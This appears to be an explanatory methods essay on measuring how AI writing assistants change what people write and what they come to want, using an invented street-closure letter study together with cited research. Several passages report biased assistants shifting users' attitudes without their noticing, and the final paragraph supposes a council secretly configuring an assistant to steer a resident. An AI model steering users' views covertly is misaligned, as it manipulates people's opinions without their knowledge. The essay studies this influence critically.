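The resident's rating of her own view before writing, the readers' rating of her letter, and her rating of her own view afterwards can all use the same scale, from 0 (keep the street open) to 100 (close it). Suppose she gives 30 before writing, readers give her letter 70, and she gives 35 afterwards without looking at the letter. The letter is 40 points from her original view. Her own view shifted by 5 points in the same direction, and the remaining 35 are the difference between the letter and her view after writing it.

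The same subtraction works for any writer:

text − before = (after − before) + (text − after)

The first bracket is the intention shift and the second is the expression gap. The equation holds for any three numbers because "after" cancels out. Whether the brackets actually measure an intention shift and an expression gap depends on how the researcher collected the numbers.

### An invented study

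All the data in this study are invented. Three hundred residents rate what they want the council to do. Chance then gives 150 of them an assistant for their letters, and the other 150 write alone. About ten blind readers rate each letter, and the writers rate what they want once more after finishing. The averages are:

| | Before | Text | After | Text − before | Intention shift | Expression gap |
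|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 60 | 74 | 64 | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| Alone | 60 | 63 | 61 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Difference | 0 | 11 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 8 |

The assistant's total effect on the letters is 11 points, which is the 14-point rise among people who used it minus the 3-point rise among people who wrote alone. Of those 11 points, 3 are intention shift and 8 are expression gap. So nearly three-quarters of the extra support the council would read in these letters is support the writers don't report when asked.

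The views of the people who wrote alone shifted by 1 point, perhaps because they had spent half an hour thinking about the street. Readers also rated their letters 2 points higher than the writers intended. The writing may have been clumsy, or readers may give higher numbers than writers do for the same position. Subtracting this group's results removes either effect, so there is no need to know which one caused the gap.

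### What has to hold

The subtraction works only if the researcher assigns people to the groups at random and doesn't move them afterward. People who are offered the assistant but refuse to let it write, as 12 of the 55 did when Abdulhai and colleagues offered a chatbot, still count as assisted. If more people drop out of one group than the other before the final rating, the groups may no longer be alike.

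Any difference between how readers and writers use the scale also has to be a constant number of points. Suppose readers avoid the ends of the scale, so their ratings change by only 15 points when what writers mean changes by 20. An assistant that shifted every writer's view by 20 points and expressed the new views perfectly would then seem to have caused an expression gap of −5 points.

Writers may also change how they use the scale. After seeing several furious suggestions, the resident might decide that her own opposition is mild and move from 30 to 40, although she wants the same thing as before. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, a review from health research, traces the term for this problem, "response shift", to a 1979 paper by Howard and colleagues. After a programme meant to make people less dogmatic, participants rated themselves as more dogmatic, although in interviews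 they described the programme as beneficial. Howard's team suspected that the participants' idea of dogmatism had changed.

Their remedy was to ask people afterwards to rate their earlier selves again, so that both ratings use the same standard. But that relies on memory, and *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* concludes that it replaces one kind of bias with another. In the social media experiment, the assistant had shifted even what people remembered thinking. It is probably safer to describe points on the scale in words from the start, for example "50: I would accept either decision".

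Finally, chance can give the groups different starting points. Suppose the assisted group had begun at 62 and ended at 64, while the other began at 58 and ended at 61. The assistant would appear to have raised support by 3 points if we compared the final ratings, but to have lowered it by 1 if we compared the changes. Comparing changes overcorrects for the different starting points, because people who give an unusually high answer once tend to give a less extreme one the next time, whatever happens in between.

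*The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) recommends analysis of covariance, which estimates how much of a difference in first ratings carries over into later ones. If half of the difference carries over, the adjusted effect is 3 − ½ × 4, or 1 point. The intention shift and expression gap still add up to the total after this adjustment, as long as every calculation uses the same writers and adjusts for the same first rating.

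### The same stance for different reasons

Now suppose both groups had instead averaged 60, 63 and 61. The total effect, the intention shift and the expression gap would all be zero. But the researcher had also asked writers for their reasons beforehand and saved the AI's suggestions. A typical assisted letter gives five reasons, three of which were not on the writer's list and first appeared in a suggestion.

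The resident's letter might look like this:

| Reason in her letter | On her list before writing | Suggested | Given again afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her shopping comes by van | Yes | No | Yes |
| There is nowhere else to unload | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ambulances would take longer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic would move to the next street | No | Yes | Yes |
| House prices would fall | No | Yes | No |

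She opposed the closure throughout, so her stance score does not change. But a council answering her would now spend most of its reply on ambulances, traffic and house prices.

The decomposition also applies to reasons. She now gives the ambulances and the traffic as her own reasons, so her intended message has changed. She doesn't mention house prices, which may be an expression gap. But she might have forgotten that reason, so the researcher should show it to her and ask whether she means it.

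People writing alone also think of new reasons. If one in five reasons in their letters is new, the assistant's effect is about two new reasons per letter, not three.

Some of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed borrowed reasons in this way. When the researchers mapped the sentences from the larger experiment, those written with an assistant also covered a narrower range of topics than those written without one. This matters to a council even if every writer agrees with the borrowed reasons, because 150 letters that mention ambulances look as if they came from 150 people who each thought of ambulances independently.

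### Shifts that cancel

An average stance can also hide opposite shifts, for example if the assistant makes supporters and opponents equally more extreme.

*Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a test without human writers. Nine language models were given 112 debate propositions and told to argue each one from an assigned stance on a five-point scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The same model then read each argument, without its earlier instructions, and chose the stance it expressed. GPT-5.4 chose the assigned stance at least 98% of the time for the two strong stances, but only 15% of the time for "agree" and 14% for "disagree". Nearly all its errors were choosing the stronger stance on the same side. These errors would mostly cancel in an average over both sides.

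The average also stays the same if an assistant instead pulls supporters and opponents towards neutral, as may have happened in the essays on money and happiness.

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem with a table that has starting stances as rows and final stances as columns. Every cell off the diagonal represents a change, and they sort the main changes into *polarisation* (a moderate stance becomes a strong one), *flipping* (a stance changes sides) and *deviation from neutrality*. In the letter study, the researcher would make one table for each group, because people writing alone also move between categories.

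Comparing with unassisted writers is just as necessary when results are split by writers' starting scores. Röttger and colleagues report that AI help raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs were at the 10th percentile for confidence, but by only 2.6 points for those at the 90th. Some of that difference could be luck, because a writer whose first paragraph happened to get harsh readers will usually score higher next time, with or without AI. The effect is probably partly real, since confidence ratings were also less spread out for the AI paragraphs (a standard deviation of 20.5 compared with 24.1). Having writers produce a second paragraph without AI would have shown how much of the difference to expect anyway.

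### Noise that looks like a gap

Averaging the absolute gaps prevents shifts in opposite directions from cancelling, but it always counts random error as a gap. If readers' ratings of a letter have a standard deviation of 20 points, their disagreement alone produces an average absolute gap of about 5 points with ten readers per letter and 7 with five. Two studies of the same assistant could therefore report different gaps only because they had different numbers of readers.

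Absolute values don't sum to the total change either. If a writer's intended position moves from 60 to 70 but the letter reads as 60, the intention shift is 10 and the expression gap is −10. These sum to zero, which is the correct total, but their absolute values sum to 20.

### Final ratings pulled towards the letter

The most serious threat to the split between 3 and 8 is that writers may base their answer to the last question on what they have just written. Two studies give good reason to expect this. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) secretly altered Swedish voters' answers to a political survey to place them in the opposite camp, and the voters detected no more than 22% of the changes. In *Depolarizing American voters*, similar false feedback made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least temporarily.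 The researchers' explanation resembles self-perception.

Suppose each writer in the invented study gives a final rating that is a quarter of the way from what they really mean to what their letter says. After correcting for this, the average ratings of what writers really mean after writing would be 60.7 with the assistant and 60.3 without it. The assistant's estimated effect on intentions would fall from 3 points to 0.3, and its estimated effect on the expression gap would rise from 8 points to 10.7. Comparing against the unassisted group doesn't remove this error, because that group's letters are closer to what its writers mean and so shift their ratings less.

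The total is still 11 points because it doesn't use the final rating. A researcher can therefore be much more confident about how far the assistant moved the letters than about how to divide that movement.

The pull isn't an error if writing the letter really changed the resident's view, because her final rating should reflect that change. *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel* describes the *saying-is-believing effect*, in which people who tailor a message to an audience later remember the topic differently and form a different impression of it. *The Influence of Communication Modality on the "Saying-Is-Believing" Effect* also reports the effect in both online and offline communication. A delayed retest helps distinguish a real change of view from an error, and so does having a random half of the writers reread their letters first.

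### How many writers

The number of writers depends on the smallest effect the researcher wants to detect. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the usual formula for comparing two averages:

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% test, the 0.84 comes from 80% power, and d is the difference divided by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 25 points, detecting an 8-point difference (d = 0.32) takes about 150 writers per group, and detecting a 3-point difference (d = 0.12) takes about 1,090. *Estimating sample sizes for binary, ordered categorical, and continuous outcomes* gives a shortcut, 16 ÷ d², that produces similar answers of 156 and 1,111.

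The invented study, with 150 writers per group, is large enough to detect the expression gap but far too small to detect the intention shift. The margin of error on each difference is about ±5.7 points, so the effect on intentions could be anywhere from −2.7 to 8.7. If the true effect were 3 points, the study would detect it only about 18% of the time. Its most likely result is a significant expression gap and a non-significant intention shift. Someone would probably conclude from this that the assistant changes the letters but not the writers' intentions, which the data wouldn't justify.

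Studies that detect a small shift by luck also exaggerate it. With 150 writers per group, a measured shift must be about 5.7 points or more to be significant, so any study that correctly detects a true 3-point shift will report it as nearly double its size or more. Naqvi and colleagues therefore advise treating published effects as upper bounds. They also advise using a small pilot to estimate how much answers vary and how many people drop out, but not how large the effect is.

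It matters which standard deviation is 25. The formula needs the one for the quantity under comparison, and for an intention shift that is the change in each person's rating. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 25, the changes do too only when the correlation between the first and last ratings is 0.5. The number of writers needed to detect a 3-point shift falls quickly as the correlation rises:

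| Correlation between first and last ratings | Comparing changes | Adjusting for the first rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,090 per group | 820 per group |
| 0.8 | 440 per group | 390 per group |

Ratings given an hour apart may well correlate at 0.8. But some of that correlation could come from people remembering and repeating their first answer, which would also hide the shift the study is meant to detect.

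Adding readers helps much less than adding writers. If the standard deviation of 25 already includes the disagreement among ten readers per letter, using only five raises the number of writers needed to detect the 8-point gap from about 153 to 163 per group, but roughly halves the number of readings. The calculation has to count writers, however many readers there are, because ten ratings of one letter are not ten independent pieces of evidence about the assistant.

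### From results to verdicts

Residents who ticked "I haven't decided" have no first rating to subtract, so the researcher should analyse them separately. If they answered before random assignment, comparing undecided residents between the two groups is still a fair test.

Each entry in the table below compares the assisted group with the group that wrote alone. "Same" means the study was precise enough to rule out a difference large enough to matter, which is a much stronger result than "not significant".

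| Stance in the letters | Writers' stance afterwards | Other evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same reasons, equally firm | No sign of a changed message; the assistant changed at most the wording |
| Same | Same | More reasons from suggestions | Same position, with borrowed reasons |
| Same on average | Same on average | More letters at the extremes, at neutral or on the other side | Shifts that cancel; report each starting group |
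| Moved | Same | Writers reject claims in their letters | The message changed and the intention did not |
| Moved | Moved as far | Writers stand by the claims later | Intentions changed, and the letters express them |
| Moved | Moved less | Writers stand by some of the claims | Some of each, in proportions that depend on trusting the final rating |
| Same | Moved | Letters match the first rating | Writers changed their minds, but their letters give their earlier view |
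| Moved | Moved | Writers were undecided beforehand | The assistant influenced a view that formed during writing |
| Too uncertain to tell | Too uncertain to tell | Any | No verdict |

These conclusions are about groups, so some individual writers in the fourth row may still have changed their minds, and some in the fifth may have sent letters they didn't mean.

### A minimum set for a small budget

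A student or a small charity could run a useful version of this study with five things:

- one rating and a short list of reasons before writing, with an "I haven't decided" box
- random assignment to write with the assistant or alone
- the same rating afterwards, with the letter closed, and then a check of each claim with it open
- about five blind readers per letter
- a saved copy of everything the assistant suggested.

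Asking writers to rate their views beforehand may make them hold on to those views a little more, but without that first rating the study can't measure an individual's intention shift. The study can leave out detailed keystroke timings and embedding distances, because neither would change many of the verdicts in the table, and an embedding distance means little without calibration.

Replacing the readers with a language model saves the most money but also needs the most care. The model Röttger and colleagues used to predict what stance readers would see in a paragraph was off by 6.15 points on average. That is accurate enough to be useful, but nobody has tested the model on letters about a street closure.

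An untrained model may do worse. In one part of *Stance Drift*, nine people labelled 100 arguments that GPT-5.4 had written about whether to abandon AI. Individual people matched the majority label 74% of the time, while GPT-5.4 matched it 47% of the time. The comparison covered only one proposition and slightly favoured the people, since each of them helped to form the majority. When the writing instruction was to disagree, most people labelled the arguments "disagree", but the model consistently labelled them "disagree strongly". A researcher who relied on the model's labels would have wrongly concluded that the writing exaggerated the intended position. Having people rate a random sample of both assisted and unassisted letters would reveal this kind of labelling error.

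About 80 writers per group are enough to detect a total effect of 11 points. But with a sample that small, the margin of error is nearly 8 points either way, so the researcher should report the intention shift as a range and not try to conclude whether a shift occurred.

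## When a changed message is evidence of a changed goal

Even if a study is large enough to establish that an assistant changed both people's letters and what they say they want, it may not show that the assistant changed their goals. That depends on which goals we mean and on whether people had any before they began writing.

### The goal of a letter and the aims behind it

The goal of a piece of writing is what the writer wants it to say and achieve. The resident wants to tell the council that she opposes the closure unless deliveries continue, so that the vans can still reach her. She also has wider aims and preferences. She wants her shopping to arrive, would enjoy a quieter street and doesn't want to fall out with her neighbours.

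The goal of a letter can change while the writer's wider aims stay the same. Suppose the assistant suggests that councils listen more to people who support a scheme. The writer decides that a friendly letter is the best way to protect her deliveries, and writes, "I support the closure, with provision for deliveries." She has changed only her tactics, but a study would record an intention shift and no expression gap, because she now means to say what the letter says.

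To detect this, a researcher can ask the writer, before and after she writes, what she hopes the letter will achieve and whether she would want the street closed if her deliveries were safe either way. If she answers no to the second question both times, her preference about the street has probably not changed.

### Three claims about goals

Someone who says that an assistant shaped a writer's goal may mean that it helped express a goal she already had, that it replaced that goal, or that it helped her form one when she had nothing settled. Each claim needs different evidence:

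| Claim | Before writing | After writing | Compared with people writing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed a goal | A settled goal | The same goal | Readers recover the goal at least as well from assisted texts |
| Replaced a goal | A settled goal | A different goal that the writer stands by | Fewer people with settled goals change them this way |
| Helped form a goal | Nothing settled | A goal that the writer stands by | Undecided people settle less often, or settle on different goals |

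An expression gap supports neither of the last two claims, because it doesn't measure what the writer meant beforehand. The resident's gap of 35 points would be the same if her view had been at 35 all along, had moved there from 10, or had formed while she was writing. Likewise, the 8-point expression gap in the invented study is not evidence that anyone's goal changed.

Forming a goal involves both reaching a decision and reaching a particular one, and an assistant could affect either. Suppose 200 residents tick "I haven't decided", and chance gives half of them an assistant. These invented results show where they end up:

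| | Support the closure | Oppose it | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 55 | 30 | 15 |
| Alone | 35 | 35 | 30 |

Most of these people would have formed a view without help, since 70 of the 100 who wrote alone did. The assistant led another 15 to decide. If that were its only effect, the 85 people who decided would probably have split about evenly, as the 70 did. Instead, 55 of them support the closure, so the assistant also affected which view people formed. We can't tell from these figures which supporters would have decided differently without the assistant.

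### Goals that writers don't have yet

Undecided writers are not unusual. In *Writing as Problem Solving*, Hayes and Flower (1980) analysed records of people thinking aloud as they wrote. They listed five main features of composition, including that writing can change the writer's goals, but their model at the time covered only the other four. In their 1981 theory, writers set goals as they compose and sometimes replace a major one because of what they have learned by writing. A goal recorded before writing may therefore differ from the one the writer ends up with.

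Galbraith and Baaijen argue that models of this kind wrongly treat ideas as stored in memory, ready to retrieve. In their account, writers create much of the content while producing sentences. They illustrate this with an invented student explaining why a balance beam tips. The student writes that the heavier side goes down, adds that this holds if the weights are in the same position, considers what happens if one is closer to the centre, and only then suggests that both weight and distance matter.

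The student may still have started with some leanings. Galbraith and Baaijen think that a network of associations from past experience guides these sentences. They call this network a disposition and think it changes too slowly to alter during one piece of writing. If they are right, an undecided resident already has leanings that no questionnaire can record, and an assistant could either draw them out or override them. They also think the process works best when each sentence responds to the writer's previous ones without an outside plan. An assistant that supplies every second sentence would presumably interfere, though their evidence comes from people writing without an assistant. They acknowledge that whether writers produce content this way is still unsettled, since ordinary problem solving might explain the same results.

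Research on choices also gives reason to doubt that a recorded goal existed before the researcher asked for it. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the second bet higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the first bet, 87% priced the second higher.

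Which bet people seemed to prefer therefore depended on how the researchers asked. Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering, especially when a choice is complex or unfamiliar. The effect is hard to remove, but researchers eventually eliminated it in experimental markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A review article, *Values and preferences*, adds that whether people construct their preferences depends on what "constructed" means. If it means only that context affects a preference, then they always do. An answer that changes with the question is therefore weak evidence that the person had no preference.

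For the resident, the practical lesson is to ask about the same thing in two ways. She could rate a closure with no exemption from 0 to 100, and later choose between that closure and leaving the street open. If she rates the closure 65 but chooses to leave the street open, she may not have a settled goal for the assistant to replace. (She may also have misread a question, so it is worth checking.)

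### Telling a new goal from a replaced one

The most direct evidence is how certain the writer was beforehand. If she moves from 30 to 70, the assistant may have replaced her goal if she was sure of the 30, but she more likely formed one if she was guessing. Confidence is easy to record. In one part of *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 200 people discussed an issue with AI personas that differed in sycophancy, and the researchers measured both their opinions and their confidence in them. However, people can feel sure of something until they have to explain it, so a writer's view may still be unsettled even if she rates her confidence as high. *Conditions for Writing to Learn* (Galbraith, 2015) cites experiments in which people rated their own understanding lower after writing out how something works.

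Asking the writer again after a delay helps rule out a goal that lasted only as long as the task. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) had students rate features of imaginary jobs, such as salary and commuting time. The students then chose between two evenly matched offers and rated the features again. They now valued the good features of their chosen job more than before and minded its bad ones less.

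In a first experiment with 28 students, this shift had disappeared a week later. A second experiment, with 82 students, used a much shorter delay. For one pair of jobs, the ratings changed as follows, on a scale from −5 to 5:

| When students rated the features | Average lean towards the job they chose |
|---|---|
| Before seeing the offers | 0.84 |
| Just after choosing | 1.56 |
| About ten minutes later | 1.01 |

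The shift faded this quickly in three of the four groups. It lasted longer among students who chose a higher salary over a short commute and a private office, and the researchers could not explain why.

A survey given straight after writing might catch a similar temporary exaggeration. But the comparison with the resident is imperfect because the students' preferences became stronger without reversing, so these experiments don't show what happens to someone who has changed sides. The jobs were also imaginary, and Simon and colleagues expect shifts to last longer when people are learning about something new or keep returning to the decision, as the resident might because she will see her street every day.

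The direction in which her view fades can also help show whether she had a settled goal. If she did and the assistant temporarily displaced it, she should drift back towards 30. If she didn't, she may become undecided again.

The writer's reasons can also help show whether she has changed her goal or only just formed one, provided she gives them without looking at the letter or using the assistant. If she has abandoned a settled goal, she should usually be able to say what she now thinks was wrong with it, while someone who has just formed a view has no earlier one to criticize. This test can fail because people sometimes remember their conclusion but forget their reasons.

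If a writer acts on the view, for example by donating to the campaign, that shows her current goal influences more than her survey answers. But it doesn't show whether she had a different goal before.

Researchers should compare assisted writers with people writing alone who were equally certain at the start. Undecided writers probably change more than confident ones even without help, so comparing undecided writers who used the assistant with confident writers who didn't would exaggerate the assistant's effect.

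The main experiments have met few of these conditions:

| Experiment | Certainty beforehand | View after a delay | Unaided reasons | Action | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* | No opinion recorded | No | No | No | People writing alone |
| *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, second experiment | Opinion recorded weeks earlier | No | No | No | People without the assistant |
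| Röttger and colleagues | Opinion and confidence recorded | No | No | No | Each writer's own paragraph |
| Hiring experiment with "Jennifer" and "John" | Nobody knew the candidates | No | No | Imaginary hiring decision, minutes later | Neutral suggestions |

The two attitude experiments provide good evidence that an assistant can change what people say they think, but they can't show whether the views people express replaced earlier ones or were newly formed. The second experiment could come closer to showing this because researchers know each person's earlier opinion, but someone who answered 3 on a five-point scale might have been firmly neutral or might never have considered the question.

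The hiring experiment is an unusually clear test of how views form, because the candidates were invented, so nobody could already have had a settled view of them. It found no clear effect on whom people hired. Kewenig and colleagues went back to their writers after a delay, but only to test whether the writers remembered their topics.

### Whether the new goal is the writer's own

Suppose the resident passes every test. She was undecided before she used the assistant, and a month later she still supports the closure, gives her own reasons and donates to the campaign. People could accept these facts and still disagree about whether the goal is really hers.

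Bhat and colleagues see a problem even if a writer agrees with every suggestion. They compare the assistant to news organisations, which Bernard Cohen said are better at telling people what to think about than what to think. Writers in their study could reject any suggestion but not choose which ones they saw. One writer who had a critical assistant recalled, "I started thinking less about the pros." People with assistants also covered a narrower range of topics in their essays than people who wrote alone.

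But the range of topics across a group is different from the range each person considers. Suppose residents writing alone give two reasons each, and between them mention twenty. With the assistant, they give four each, nearly all from the same six. The council hears fewer different arguments, but each resident may have considered more. Each assistant in the experiment also offered arguments for only one side, so some of the narrowing came from the experiment's design. A tool that offered arguments on both sides might broaden the range. The concern is strongest when new reasons for one side displace reasons for the other, as that writer described. A researcher could check for this by asking people to list considerations on both sides without looking at the text.

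Others would say that a view belongs to the writer if she endorses it on reflection, whatever prompted it. Among the writers in the British experiment who preferred the AI paragraph, just over half said it better reflected their opinion. One person Bhat and colleagues interviewed had moved away from an "original neutral stance" but "was fine with it", and had always felt able to take the suggestions back. It would be patronising to tell such a writer that they are wrong about their own opinion just because a machine suggested it.

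However, the suggestions may also have influenced the judgment the writer uses to endorse them. People in the attitude experiments tended not to notice that their views had changed, according to Scientific American, and learning about the bias didn't undo the shift. Those who learned about the bias afterwards and kept their new view had, in a sense, endorsed it knowing its source, but they knew only that the assistant was biased, not that their own view had changed.

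A stricter test would show the resident her earlier rating and the suggestions that preceded the change, then ask what she thinks now. Only a random half of the writers should see this record, because seeing an old answer could itself lead people to return to it. If she keeps her new view, there is a much stronger case that it is hers. Hidden influence can't be enough to make an opinion someone else's, because then nobody would have opinions of their own. Even if she would have reached a different view alone, that view would also have had causes she couldn't see.

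A third response is that teachers, editors and friends have always done this. Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, points to the extensive resources that go into education and public-awareness campaigns. Galbraith describes philosophy students who developed their ideas in conversation while writing a text together, and students who were asked in their learning journals how the material mattered to them personally. The journal writers showed better critical reflection than students who answered only the standard prompts. We would not normally say that the students' conclusions belonged to their teacher.

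These examples mostly involve questions, though, and the students had to supply the answers. An inline assistant supplies a finished sentence before the writer has worked out what she thinks. She may not know who configured it or why, and the same configuration can push thousands of people in one direction. But editors also write sentences for people, textbooks reach millions of readers, and designers can make an assistant that only asks questions. So the objection is to particular kinds of help, whether a person or a program provides them. Researchers could compare human and AI help by giving some writers a human tutor who makes the same suggestions as the assistant. But if both changed writers' goals equally often, that would not show that either was acceptable.

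*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) shows the limits of such measurements. People reported their views on policy, had a chance to reflect, discussed the issues in groups and reported their views again. From the first report to the last, the views of those who reflected with an AI changed by an average of 0.73 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.76 and 0.79 in the other two groups. The researchers infer that the AI caused more of the change to happen before the discussion. They also say that a shift after reflecting with the AI could mean that people had weighed other perspectives, or that the AI had steered them. The similar averages don't show which happened, because two groups can move equally far towards different positions.

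Even a complete record of what caused a change would not show whether the change was legitimate. Slovic discusses the philosopher MacLean's argument that if patients construct their preferences while a doctor explains treatment options, the doctor can't avoid helping to construct them. MacLean thinks doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but offers no simple rule for when help becomes domination.

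The same problem arises if the council provides the resident's assistant and secretly sets it to favour the closure. Her ratings, letter and suggestion log could be the same as if she had chosen the assistant herself and asked it to argue for closing the street. Most people would object only to the secret arrangement, because the council chose how the assistant would influence her and she didn't know about it.
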